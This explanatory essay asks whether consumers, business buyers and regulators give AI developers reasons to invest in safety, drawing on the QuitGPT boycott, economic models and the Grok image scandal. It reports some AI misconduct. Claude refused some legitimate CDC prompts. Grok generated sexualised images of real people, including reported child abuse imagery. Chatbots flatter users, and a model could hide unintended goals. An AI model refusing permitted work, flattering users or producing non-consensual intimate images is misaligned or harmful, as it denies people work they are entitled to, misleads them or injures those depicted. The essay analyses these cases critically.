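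The Similarweb shares come from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), and the Graphite estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Similarweb's figures leave out mobile apps. Counting sessions gives more weight to people who open a chatbot many times a day, which favours a product with devoted users.

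ChatGPT also kept growing as its share fell, since rivals were mostly winning a larger part of a growing market. Monthly visits to its website rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, and its weekly users grew from about 900 million in February to 1.2 billion in December. It still had over a billion monthly users in June, when *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the drop.

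Churn, the share of users who leave in a given period, is a better measure of whether people stay with a product. Apptopia found that Claude's churn fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026, while ChatGPT's was 25%, the lowest of any chatbot it measured. Almost all of Claude's improvement came before the Pentagon dispute, so the boycott can't have caused it.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* provides the most detailed evidence on paying customers. It used emailed receipts from a panel of Americans to check whether people paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025 were still paying for it on 30 June 2026. Of the 40,857 who initially paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who initially paid for both. Of those who started with both, 24.7% ended with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT.

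The gap is too large to be sampling error, but, as YipitData warns, it doesn't show that Claude drew people away. Someone who pays for two chatbots has an obvious reason to drop one, and may be a programmer who prefers Claude for coding. The panel is also slightly more male and better off than the population, and some cancellations don't appear in the receipts.

The groups are also badly suited to measuring the boycott. Everyone in the second group was already paying for Claude two months before the Pentagon agreement, so the comparison doesn't count people who first switched in March as Claude customers. Those who began with both subscriptions were less than 6% of the panel. Even if Claude had caused the whole gap between the groups, the gap would amount to under half a percent of the ChatGPT subscribers in the study.

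ChatGPT was losing market share long before the campaign. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that its share of American mobile use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Google's Gemini gained most of what ChatGPT lost in the months before the boycott. Google can put Gemini in front of anyone who uses Android phones or its search engine, an advantage unrelated to principles about military AI.

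Claude's rise had other causes too. Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads in early February promoting Claude as an ad-free chatbot, just as ChatGPT was introducing ads. Claude's daily users rose 11% as a result, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Claude was also popular with programmers. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising, and "not necessarily" to public support for Anthropic in its dispute with the government.

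That judgement was made only days after the dispute and probably understates its effect. Better coding tools don't easily explain a near-fourfold jump in ChatGPT uninstalls on one day. Most likely, the dispute introduced many people to Claude, and those who stayed did so mainly because they liked using it. If so, Anthropic gained lasting customers by taking a stand on principle, but their later renewals don't indicate whether they still care about the principle.

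### What a million cancellations would cost

If one million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of its annualised revenue of $50 billion. The organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations comes to $48 million, or 0.1%. A campaign would need more than ten million cancellations, roughly one paying customer in ten, to cut OpenAI's revenue by 5%.

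The effect on profit could be smaller, because OpenAI no longer pays for the computing those customers used. A very heavy user on a $20-a-month plan may cost more than that to serve.

Ordinary turnover also hides a boycott. If the 50 million consumers who subscribed in February had left at the same rate as YipitData's larger group, nearly ten million would have gone within six months, for reasons such as price, boredom or the end of a university course. The campaign's 200,000 would be about 2% of that, so someone at OpenAI who looked only at the six-month total could easily miss them.

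Alberto argues against the boycott by comparing it to an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2018. Groups of 20 people settled on a shared convention, and then a few planted members tried to change it. The planted members failed when they made up less than a quarter of the group and converted everyone when they reached a quarter. A quarter of ChatGPT's users at the time would have been 225 million people.

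As Alberto concedes, the threshold may not carry over to products. The people in Centola's experiment were trying to match each other's choices, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can leave without waiting for anyone else. A company's managers can also start to worry before they lose a quarter of their customers.

OpenAI might worry about losing 0.1% of its subscribers for several reasons. A sudden loss is more visible than the same loss spread over a year, and it raises the question of how many more people will leave. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it needed investors to believe it would keep growing. Subscribers who leave usually go to a rival, pay it instead, and get into the habit of using its product. And employees who see friends deleting the company's product may start answering calls from recruiters.

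A boycott can also spread to bigger buyers. QuitGPT's organisers said one person at the University of Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to end a contract worth over a million dollars a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose about as much revenue as if 4,200 people cancelled the Plus plan.

Supporters and sceptics disagree about how easily such pressure can grow. The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT in the Irish Examiner essay *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, says cancelling takes ten seconds. He thinks boycotts succeed when they have one clear target and people have good alternatives, as with Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. MediaPost replied that boycotts seldom work even when customers understand what they are buying and can go elsewhere, and that most AI users can't do either.

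Bregman is more convincing on alternatives, since millions of people downloaded Claude in March. MediaPost's point about understanding is harder to answer. People deciding whether to boycott a company over a political donation can read about the donation in the news, but judging the quality of the company's safety tests would be much more difficult.

### Should people worried about AI risk pay?

Some people who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe still find chatbots extremely useful. For them, whether to pay $20 a month for a subscription is both a moral and a practical question.

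One reason to pay for Claude is that it does some good if Anthropic's success makes its rivals safer, an effect known as a "race to the top". This is a better argument for switching than for starting a first subscription. A person who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves $240 a year from one developer to the other without changing the industry's total income. A new subscription needs a stronger justification because it adds $240 a year to that total.

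The opposing argument is that every frontier developer, including the careful ones, uses its income to build more powerful models. By early 2026 Anthropic had made long-term computing commitments of more than $417 billion, according to Reuters. Subscriptions pay for only a small part of that, but lenders and investors provide money because sales are growing, so each dollar from a customer may bring in several more from them. Anyone who thinks the race itself is the main danger has reason to avoid paying any of the competitors.

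Choosing between these arguments requires judging whether Anthropic's success improves its rivals' conduct more than it speeds them up, a question that is still disputed.

Small effects can matter if the stakes are large enough, which is one answer to the common objection that a single subscription makes no difference. A $240 subscription is about one part in 200 million of OpenAI's yearly revenue. Philosophers have long argued about the same problem with buying meat. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagined a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who give up chicken change nothing, but one in 25 prevents an entire order, so on average each customer saves one chicken.

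The same reasoning applies to a company's policies. Suppose OpenAI would drop a contract once 100,000 people cancelled their subscriptions over it. A subscriber who has no idea how many others have cancelled might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the decision by cancelling, and if they did tip it, they would be responsible for the whole change.

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that real businesses have a lot of slack, so the chance of changing a decision can be far lower than this average suggests. His objection is strong here because ordinary churn is so high. A cancellation that looks like millions of others is very unlikely to change a policy, although the company still loses $240.

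A coordinated boycott partly overcomes this problem. If people cancel their subscriptions in the same week and give the same reason, the company can see the jump in cancellations and knows what caused it. Coordination also lets each person judge whether enough others are joining to make the effort worthwhile.

QuitGPT, however, was a poor way to express concern about catastrophic risk. Its demands were about political donations, surveillance and weapons, and its organisers said they were not an anti-AI movement. Someone who cancelled because they thought OpenAI was building dangerous models too fast would have added to the numbers of a campaign about other issues. Many of those who left also switched to another company in the AI race.

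A boycott over safety would need its own demand, one that a company could meet and outsiders could check. For example, customers could demand a promise to let outside testers finish their work before the company uses a new model widely. OpenAI did not do this for the model in the July 2026 safety index. Without such a demand, a company has no way to win its customers back by becoming safer.

Giving up a subscription has drawbacks too. A person who works on AI safety may need the strongest models to study them, or may get more done with their help. If a chatbot saves such a person even a few hours a month, refusing to pay for it could set back the cause the refusal was meant to help. Using a free version is a compromise, but it still adds to the user totals that impress investors, and the user may see advertisements that earn the company money.

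Others suggest paying for the subscription and donating the same amount to a charity that works on AI risk. Independent testers and policy groups have tiny budgets compared with the developers, so $240 probably makes more difference to them than to OpenAI. If so, the donation could easily outweigh any harm the subscription does.

A donation meant to offset a subscription would do just as much good without the subscription, and it can't make the payment harmless. It gives the donor a reason to subscribe only if the product is worth buying by itself or if they wouldn't otherwise have donated. In the second case, the pairing is worth keeping as long as the donation renews automatically with the subscription.

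## When consumers reward safety and when they cannot

Customers can reward a safer chatbot only if they know which one is safer. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before paying from those they discover by using a product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. One of their examples was an appendix operation, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

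### What a buyer can judge

| When a buyer can judge it | AI safety features |
|---|---|
| Before paying | Age limits, parental controls, a written promise not to train on users' chats |
| Through use | Rudeness, needless refusals, false answers that the user later checks |
| Never | Resistance to misuse by other people, hidden aims, security of the model against theft |

Customers wouldn't notice if thieves copied a developer's most powerful model, because their chats would work as before. A model could also have goals its developer didn't intend and hasn't detected, yet be polite and useful in every conversation with customers.

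Consumers can only partly see how safe some features are. A parent can read that a chatbot is for people over 13 but can't see how many younger children get past the check. Nor can customers tell whether a company keeps its promise not to train on their chats. Users may also never discover that an answer was false, for example if they get bad advice about mixing two medicines but happen to come to no harm. Flattery is even harder for consumer choice to discourage, because users often like it.

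Customers could wait for accidents and then avoid the companies responsible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that this leaves consumers and the public exposed to harm in the meantime, which matters most if a failure is catastrophic or irreversible.

### Why hidden quality tends to disappear

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of good cars, so some of them don't sell. The average car on the market is then worse, so buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

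The same thing could happen to AI companies. Suppose a careful company spends $18 a month on each subscriber and a careless one spends $12. Customers would pay $22 for a careful product and $14 for a careless one, but they can't tell which is which. If four in ten products are careful, customers will pay up to $17.20 for any of them. At that price, the careful company loses 80 cents a month on each subscriber, while the careless one makes $5.20. Careful companies quit or spend less on safety, and eventually only careless products remain, at $14. This is wasteful because a careful product is worth $4 more than it costs to provide, and a careless one only $2 more.

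If most companies were careful with their products, the price would cover the cost of that care. But any one company could save $6 a month per subscriber by skimping on it, and its customers wouldn't notice.

Akerlof's argument applies better to a stranger selling one car than to a company that needs its subscribers to renew every month. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that a firm will keep its quality up if it charges enough above cost to have future profits to lose. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro argued that this premium repays a firm for the period when it was new and had to sell good products cheaply because buyers did not yet recognise their quality. Both arguments assume that buyers eventually learn the quality of what they bought.

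### When a reputation is worth protecting

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a company earns a margin of *m* a year and could save *c* a year by skimping on safety. Each year it skimps, outsiders catch it with probability *d*. If caught, it permanently loses a share λ of its margin and goes back to safe practice. The discount factor δ is how much a dollar received next year is worth to the company today, so δ = 0.9 means 90 cents.

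Getting caught costs the company λ*m* every year from next year on. In today's money, that is λ*m*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals λ*m*δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by the chance of getting caught gives the expected loss from a year of skimping. Safety therefore pays if

*c* ≤ λ · *d* · *m* · δ/(1 − δ).

The same limit applies to a company that plans to skimp every year until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice each year.

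The table shows the most a company would spend on safety to protect its reputation if its margin is 100 and a scandal would cost it a tenth of that margin.

| Situation | *d* | δ | Most the company would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders catch half of all skimping | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Outsiders catch one case in twenty | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Outsiders catch half, but customers return after a year | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
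| Outsiders catch half, but the company cares little about later years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Millions of users will soon notice if a chatbot is rude, so *d* is close to 1 and the company has good reason to fix the problem. But *d* may be tiny for weak protection against theft. Forgetful customers weaken the incentive as much as poor detection does, and so does impatience, which is likely in a company that is running out of money or believes the next year will decide who wins the AI race.

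The calculation leaves out some things that favour safety, such as staff who would resign over a scandal. It also assumes the company has profits to lose. If competition pushes prices down to cost, *m* is close to zero, and the company's reputation is worth protecting only if it expects to earn more later.

The condition does not include harm to outsiders. The limit is the same whether a careless practice does them $1,000 or $1 billion in damage, unless the damage makes exposure more likely or customers angrier. A court or regulator can change this by making the company pay. In the second row of the table, a fine of 200, due as soon as outsiders catch the company, would raise the limit from 4.5 to 14.5.

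### What AI users know about their products

Much of the evidence on whether customers would pay for hidden qualities concerns privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026, with results weighted to match the age and education of US AI users.

More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use data from their conversations. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trains on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Older people were just as concerned as younger ones but knew much less about training policies.

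Zou concludes that the gap between concern and action is mainly an information problem. Out of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting one's history, people who knew their assistant's training policy used 0.34 more than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more tools.

This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of knowledge relative to concern. A person either knows the policy or doesn't, whereas concern can differ by four points, which would be associated with about 0.67 more tools. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already want to protect their data have a reason to look up the policy. Still, four in five people are concerned and most don't know what their assistant does, so making them more worried is unlikely to help much.

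Zou also asked people to rank the companies they trust, then compared each pair of assistants among the respondents who had ranked both.

| Assistant | Users who rely on it most | Trust against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.2% | Beat Gemini 60–40 and Copilot 61–39, lost to Claude 41–59 |
| Gemini | 25.4% | Beat Copilot 57–43, lost to ChatGPT 40–60 and Claude 34–66 |
| Claude | 7.0% | Beat ChatGPT 59–41 and Gemini 66–34 |
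| Copilot | 4.1% | Lost to ChatGPT 39–61 and Gemini 43–57 |

Claude, the most trusted assistant, was the main one for only 7% of users. If trust decided what people use, its share should have been far larger. But the other three assistants in the table rank in the same order for trust and market share.

Claude's users also trusted it much more than non-users did. Among users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou interprets this as trust that a company earns through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. ChatGPT had a gap too, with about 78% of its users and 54% of non-users placing it in their top three, so Claude's users are not unusually trusting of their own product.

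People probably can't learn how a developer stores their data by using its assistant. They probably infer it from what they can observe, such as accurate answers and a careful tone. This gives a developer some reason to be careful about what users can see, but a company with poor security could earn the same trust by making its assistant polite.

### What people say they would pay

Zou's survey included a choice experiment to measure how much people would pay for privacy. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, with the option to refuse both. The plans differed in their monthly price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because these features varied independently, Zou could estimate how large a price increase would offset the appeal of each one.

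| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

Avoiding human review was worth more to people when the task was sensitive, rising from $9.45 for tasks they didn't consider sensitive to $15.24 for the most sensitive ones. Price was still the most common reason for a choice, and participants named it as their main reason 38% of the time.

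At more than half the price of a typical $20 subscription, $11.20 would be a strong incentive if people actually paid it. But the plans were hypothetical, and nobody had to pay. Zou warns that the values are better for comparing features than for predicting market prices. They also exclude the choices in which people refused both plans. Zou works for Profound, a marketing-analytics firm, so the study isn't disinterested academic work, although Zou describes the methods in detail.

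The experiment also covers only privacy, which can conflict with other aspects of safety. A developer that suspects someone is using its model to plan an attack may need an employee to read the conversation, and the feature customers valued most would make that harder. Participants did not choose between a plan that resists misuse and one that doesn't, and resisting misuse would mostly benefit people other than the customer.

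### What people do when the choice is real

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran an experiment with small amounts of real money, in which 50 coins were worth a dollar. The 610 participants visited a simulated online shop, where they could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or share personal data and have an AI system choose a personalised one worth 35. If the data leaked, a seller's algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more.

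When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, about half chose the AI, the same as in a comparison group that faced a random surcharge instead. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those sharing details such as their age and income chose the AI, compared with 56% of those facing the surcharge. Customers who can't tell how risky a product is may therefore avoid safe products along with dangerous ones, so a careful company has a reason to want reliable information in the market.

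Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee them a leak-free second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. Bidding more than 15 coins made no financial sense, because the AI could add at most 15 coins to the value of a basket. People who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 among those who had not used it.

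There are reasons to be more cautious than Erlei and colleagues, who see this as strong demand for verified labels. The sensible maximum of 15 was also the middle of the permitted range, and unsure people often pick the middle. Bids were about the same in the group that faced a random surcharge, which suggests people were mostly paying to avoid losing money rather than to protect their privacy. The label was also perfectly accurate, whereas researchers have found the privacy labels on Apple's App Store don't always match what apps do.

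A larger field experiment is less encouraging. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) studied students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology choosing a Bitcoin wallet. The experiment included 3,108 students, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for small incentives. Small obstacles to finding the more private wallet also changed what students chose. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made them less likely to avoid surveillance, whatever preferences they had stated.

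The effect of irrelevant reassurance makes it harder for reputation to solve Akerlof's problem. If a soothing sentence works as well as real protection, a careless company can write the sentence and skip the protection. However, a student choosing a wallet for some free Bitcoin had less at stake than someone who tells a chatbot about their marriage, and Zou's results suggest that people care more when the subject is sensitive.

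Together, the studies suggest that people will pay for protection when someone shows it to them, explains how it benefits them and guarantees that it works, but AI customers rarely get all three.

Switching between assistants is less of an obstacle. In late 2025, 82.4% of the 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. Respondents came mainly from online technology communities, so they were unusually keen users. In Zou's broader sample, four in five had also tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks.

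People who already use two assistants can easily switch to the other if they notice something wrong with one. The most common frustrations Awan and colleagues recorded were false answers and content filtering. Complaints about false answers give developers a reason to make models more accurate, but complaints about filtering push them to remove restrictions, both needless ones and ones that protect other people. xAI's Grok attracted users partly because of its content policy.

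### Harm to people who aren't customers

Reliable labels could help customers choose products with qualities they want but cannot see. Labels would do much less about externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller. As Bengio and colleagues point out, companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, saving the world $100 million a year on average. If the damage fell evenly on eight billion people, each person's share of the saving would be 1.25 cents a year. A developer with 100 million subscribers, all fully informed and thinking only of themselves, could collect at most $1.25 million a year for the safeguard. It might collect less, since subscribers would be protected whether they paid or not.

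People sometimes spend money for the sake of strangers, as some users did when they left ChatGPT over its Pentagon agreement. But a company can't count on this, especially when its customers want the thing that does the harm.

That happened with Grok, which is built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users posted photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire (Computer Weekly, *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 2026). Of the people in those images, 81% appeared to be women and 2% to be 18 or younger. A New York Times headline cited in Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) reported millions of sexualised images in days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break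 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

The person who typed the request got what they wanted, while the person harmed was the one in the photograph, who had no subscription to cancel. Some victims used X and could have left, but that wouldn't have stopped anyone from uploading their picture.

In the reputation condition, exposure was almost certain, because the images appeared in public. Safety was probably cheap too. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so even a much larger team would have been a minor expense for a company spending heavily on computing. The missing factor was λ, the share of business that a scandal drives away. If customers don't leave, reputation can't justify any spending on safety, even when exposure is certain.

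### What Grok's customers did

Grok gained users during the scandal. Its American market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The figures come from Apptopia, whose own post reports a rise from 12% to 15.2% of daily users. The two sets probably differ because Reuters' figures cover only ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whose January shares add up to about 100%. Grok's share grew by three to four percentage points on either measure.

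This doesn't prove that the images attracted people. An analyst at Emarketer told Reuters that Grok's growth probably came mainly from X promoting it across its network, and Grok had been growing throughout 2025. Some customers may have left in disgust while a larger number joined. But Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as news of the images broke, so the publicity didn't stop people from trying the app.

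At a February staff meeting that xAI posted on X, an executive boasted that the company's tools had generated six billion images in 30 days, six times a figure Google had given for its own image generator.

### Who moved first

Of the customers, app stores and regulators who could have put pressure on xAI, a regulator has the earliest documented action.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
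| 5 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 9 January | xAI | Limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| By 15 January | X | Said it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January | Apple | Privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store |
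| 26 January | European Commission | Opened its own investigation |

Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater (Ofcom, 2026). The first restriction on Grok came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which suggests that its demand mattered. But by then X also faced worldwide press coverage and angry politicians, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

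The restriction probably reduced the number of images, but it was a strange remedy. Anyone willing to pay could still make them, and the company would earn money from people who subscribed to do so. Lawmakers and victims called the restriction insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

The change in mid-January went further. It applied to all users of the public Grok account on X worldwide, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in places where such images are illegal.

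Apple's part in this stayed secret until April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to US senators. 9to5Mac explains that Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after complaints and news coverage, and told them to plan better moderation. Apple later found that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple accepted a later version.

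Apple's threat was market discipline from a business partner, and it was far stronger than any a subscriber could make, since removal would have cut Grok off from new iPhone users. But Apple was itself under political pressure. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Luján urge Apple and Google to remove X* asked for immediate removal of both apps, and Apple didn't go that far. Apple also made its threat in private, so other developers couldn't learn from it at the time what Apple would refuse to sell.

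Apple could also reach the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom could not. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate how that service created illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. The Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages.

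Early that month, after Apple's threat, Reuters found that the Grok account on X no longer produced such images but that the separate chatbot still did when prompted. The company had fixed the version that everyone could see and a regulator was investigating, but had done less about the private one.

### What changed in the law

British law tightened quickly. On 6 February it became illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Previously the offence was sharing such an image or threatening to. Ofcom's investigation of X moved much more slowly. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that in October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, and that the case was still open.

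The European Commission, which is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, hadn't decided its case by early December either. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Act thus already required X to look for this kind of danger before the scandal began, but nobody had made X include Grok in its reports.

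On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems made to generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This second provision matters most for a general-purpose chatbot like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026), so developers now have a financial reason to install these safeguards even if none of their customers want them.

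Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the ones it had. She has some early support, since nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU in the first days of the ban, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It is too early to judge the ban by that, and regulators will probably find it easier to fine xAI, which has a known owner and European customers, than an anonymous website. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

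## Business customers and governments as buyers

A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers may have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A consumer may never discover a false answer, but an airline that loses such a case knows about it and has reason to want a more accurate model.

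Businesses can press a developer in ways that consumers can't. They can test a model on their own work before buying it, ask to see confidential test results, and write the developer's promises into the contract. They also buy in bulk, so a developer has more to lose if one of them leaves.

### What buyers check

The US government's vetting of Claude became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an 18-month review before Anthropic got clearance to support classified work. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's, without supervision from Anthropic.

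Such checks mostly show whether a model is secure and does the buyer's work well. Buyers have less reason to check whether it would help a stranger build a weapon.

Much less is known about ordinary businesses. Their contracts are usually confidential, and many surveys of business buyers come from firms that sell AI or invest in it, so it is hard to say how often safety decides a purchase. Two examples in the court record are not encouraging. After the government moved against Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, so Anthropic worked to get them answered. The CDC had a good reason to want fewer refusals, but other customers may want them for worse reasons.

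### One provider and several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much a model provider and its business customers would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. One provider sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
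2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer. The model's provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model because it saves agencies money.

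A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The provider's data is less relevant to the firm's particular task, so ρ is between 0 and 1. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly it reduces them. Each firm adds data until the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, reaches a target of

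(β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of a unit of data and *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider has already reached the target, the firm adds nothing.

Competition affects *A*. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their combined profit. With five firms, a β of 1 and moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas put each firm's target about 53% above the level that is best for industry profit.

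That is too much safety only from the industry's point of view. If we also count what customers gain from cheaper services, the same five firms set their safety targets about 3% too low. This estimate leaves out the harm accidents do to customers. More competition can also reduce safety. Going from two firms to five cuts each firm's target by about 17%, because each one sells less and so saves less by reducing its unit cost.

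The provider may invest too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider $3 million and save five agencies $1 million each. If the provider can recover only half of that $5 million through higher fees, it would lose $500,000 on the improvement, so it doesn't make it. The agencies would gain by paying for the improvement together, but they bargain separately.

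This doesn't always make the final products less safe, since the firms make up the difference to reach their target. Often it just means that five firms each pay for work the provider could have done once. The products do end up less safe if the provider's best investment would have taken the model beyond that target.

In Tsoy's model of a market with several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, because a rival's offer helps a firm bargain over price without changing how much money safety saves the firm. This weakens the case for a race to the top, though the model leaves out reputation and recruitment, which Amodei emphasises.

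The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are alike and that extra safety training never makes an AI system less useful.

In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider has no liability. In an extension, Tsoy finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability can increase safety spending, but it can also decrease it if the accidents are mostly unavoidable and the extra costs reduce everyone's profits. In either version, an injury to a stranger affects safety spending only if someone in the supply chain has to pay for it.

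### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak minimum can make products less safe.

In one model, a developer and a specialist business first agree how to share the revenue from a product. The developer then invests in the product's safety, and the specialist adds to that investment. If the law sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist's finished product, the developer can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

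Suppose they share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 8, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Legal minimum for the finished product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | About 0.5 | About 4.5 | 5 |

Without a minimum, the developer receives 16, spends 4 and keeps 12. With a minimum of 3.5, it spends nothing and keeps 14. The specialist's profit falls from 12 to 1.75, but that is still better than abandoning the product. In this example, any minimum between 3 and 4 makes the product less safe. Requiring the developer to add at least 2 itself would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen minimums for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off.

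Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and left out competition between firms and a detailed bargaining process. The timing of the bargaining probably matters most. In the example above, the companies agree on their shares before the developer invests, so a developer that skimps on safety still gets its half. In Tsoy's model they bargain after the developer invests, and a firm that has to pay for the missing safety work will pay a lower fee.

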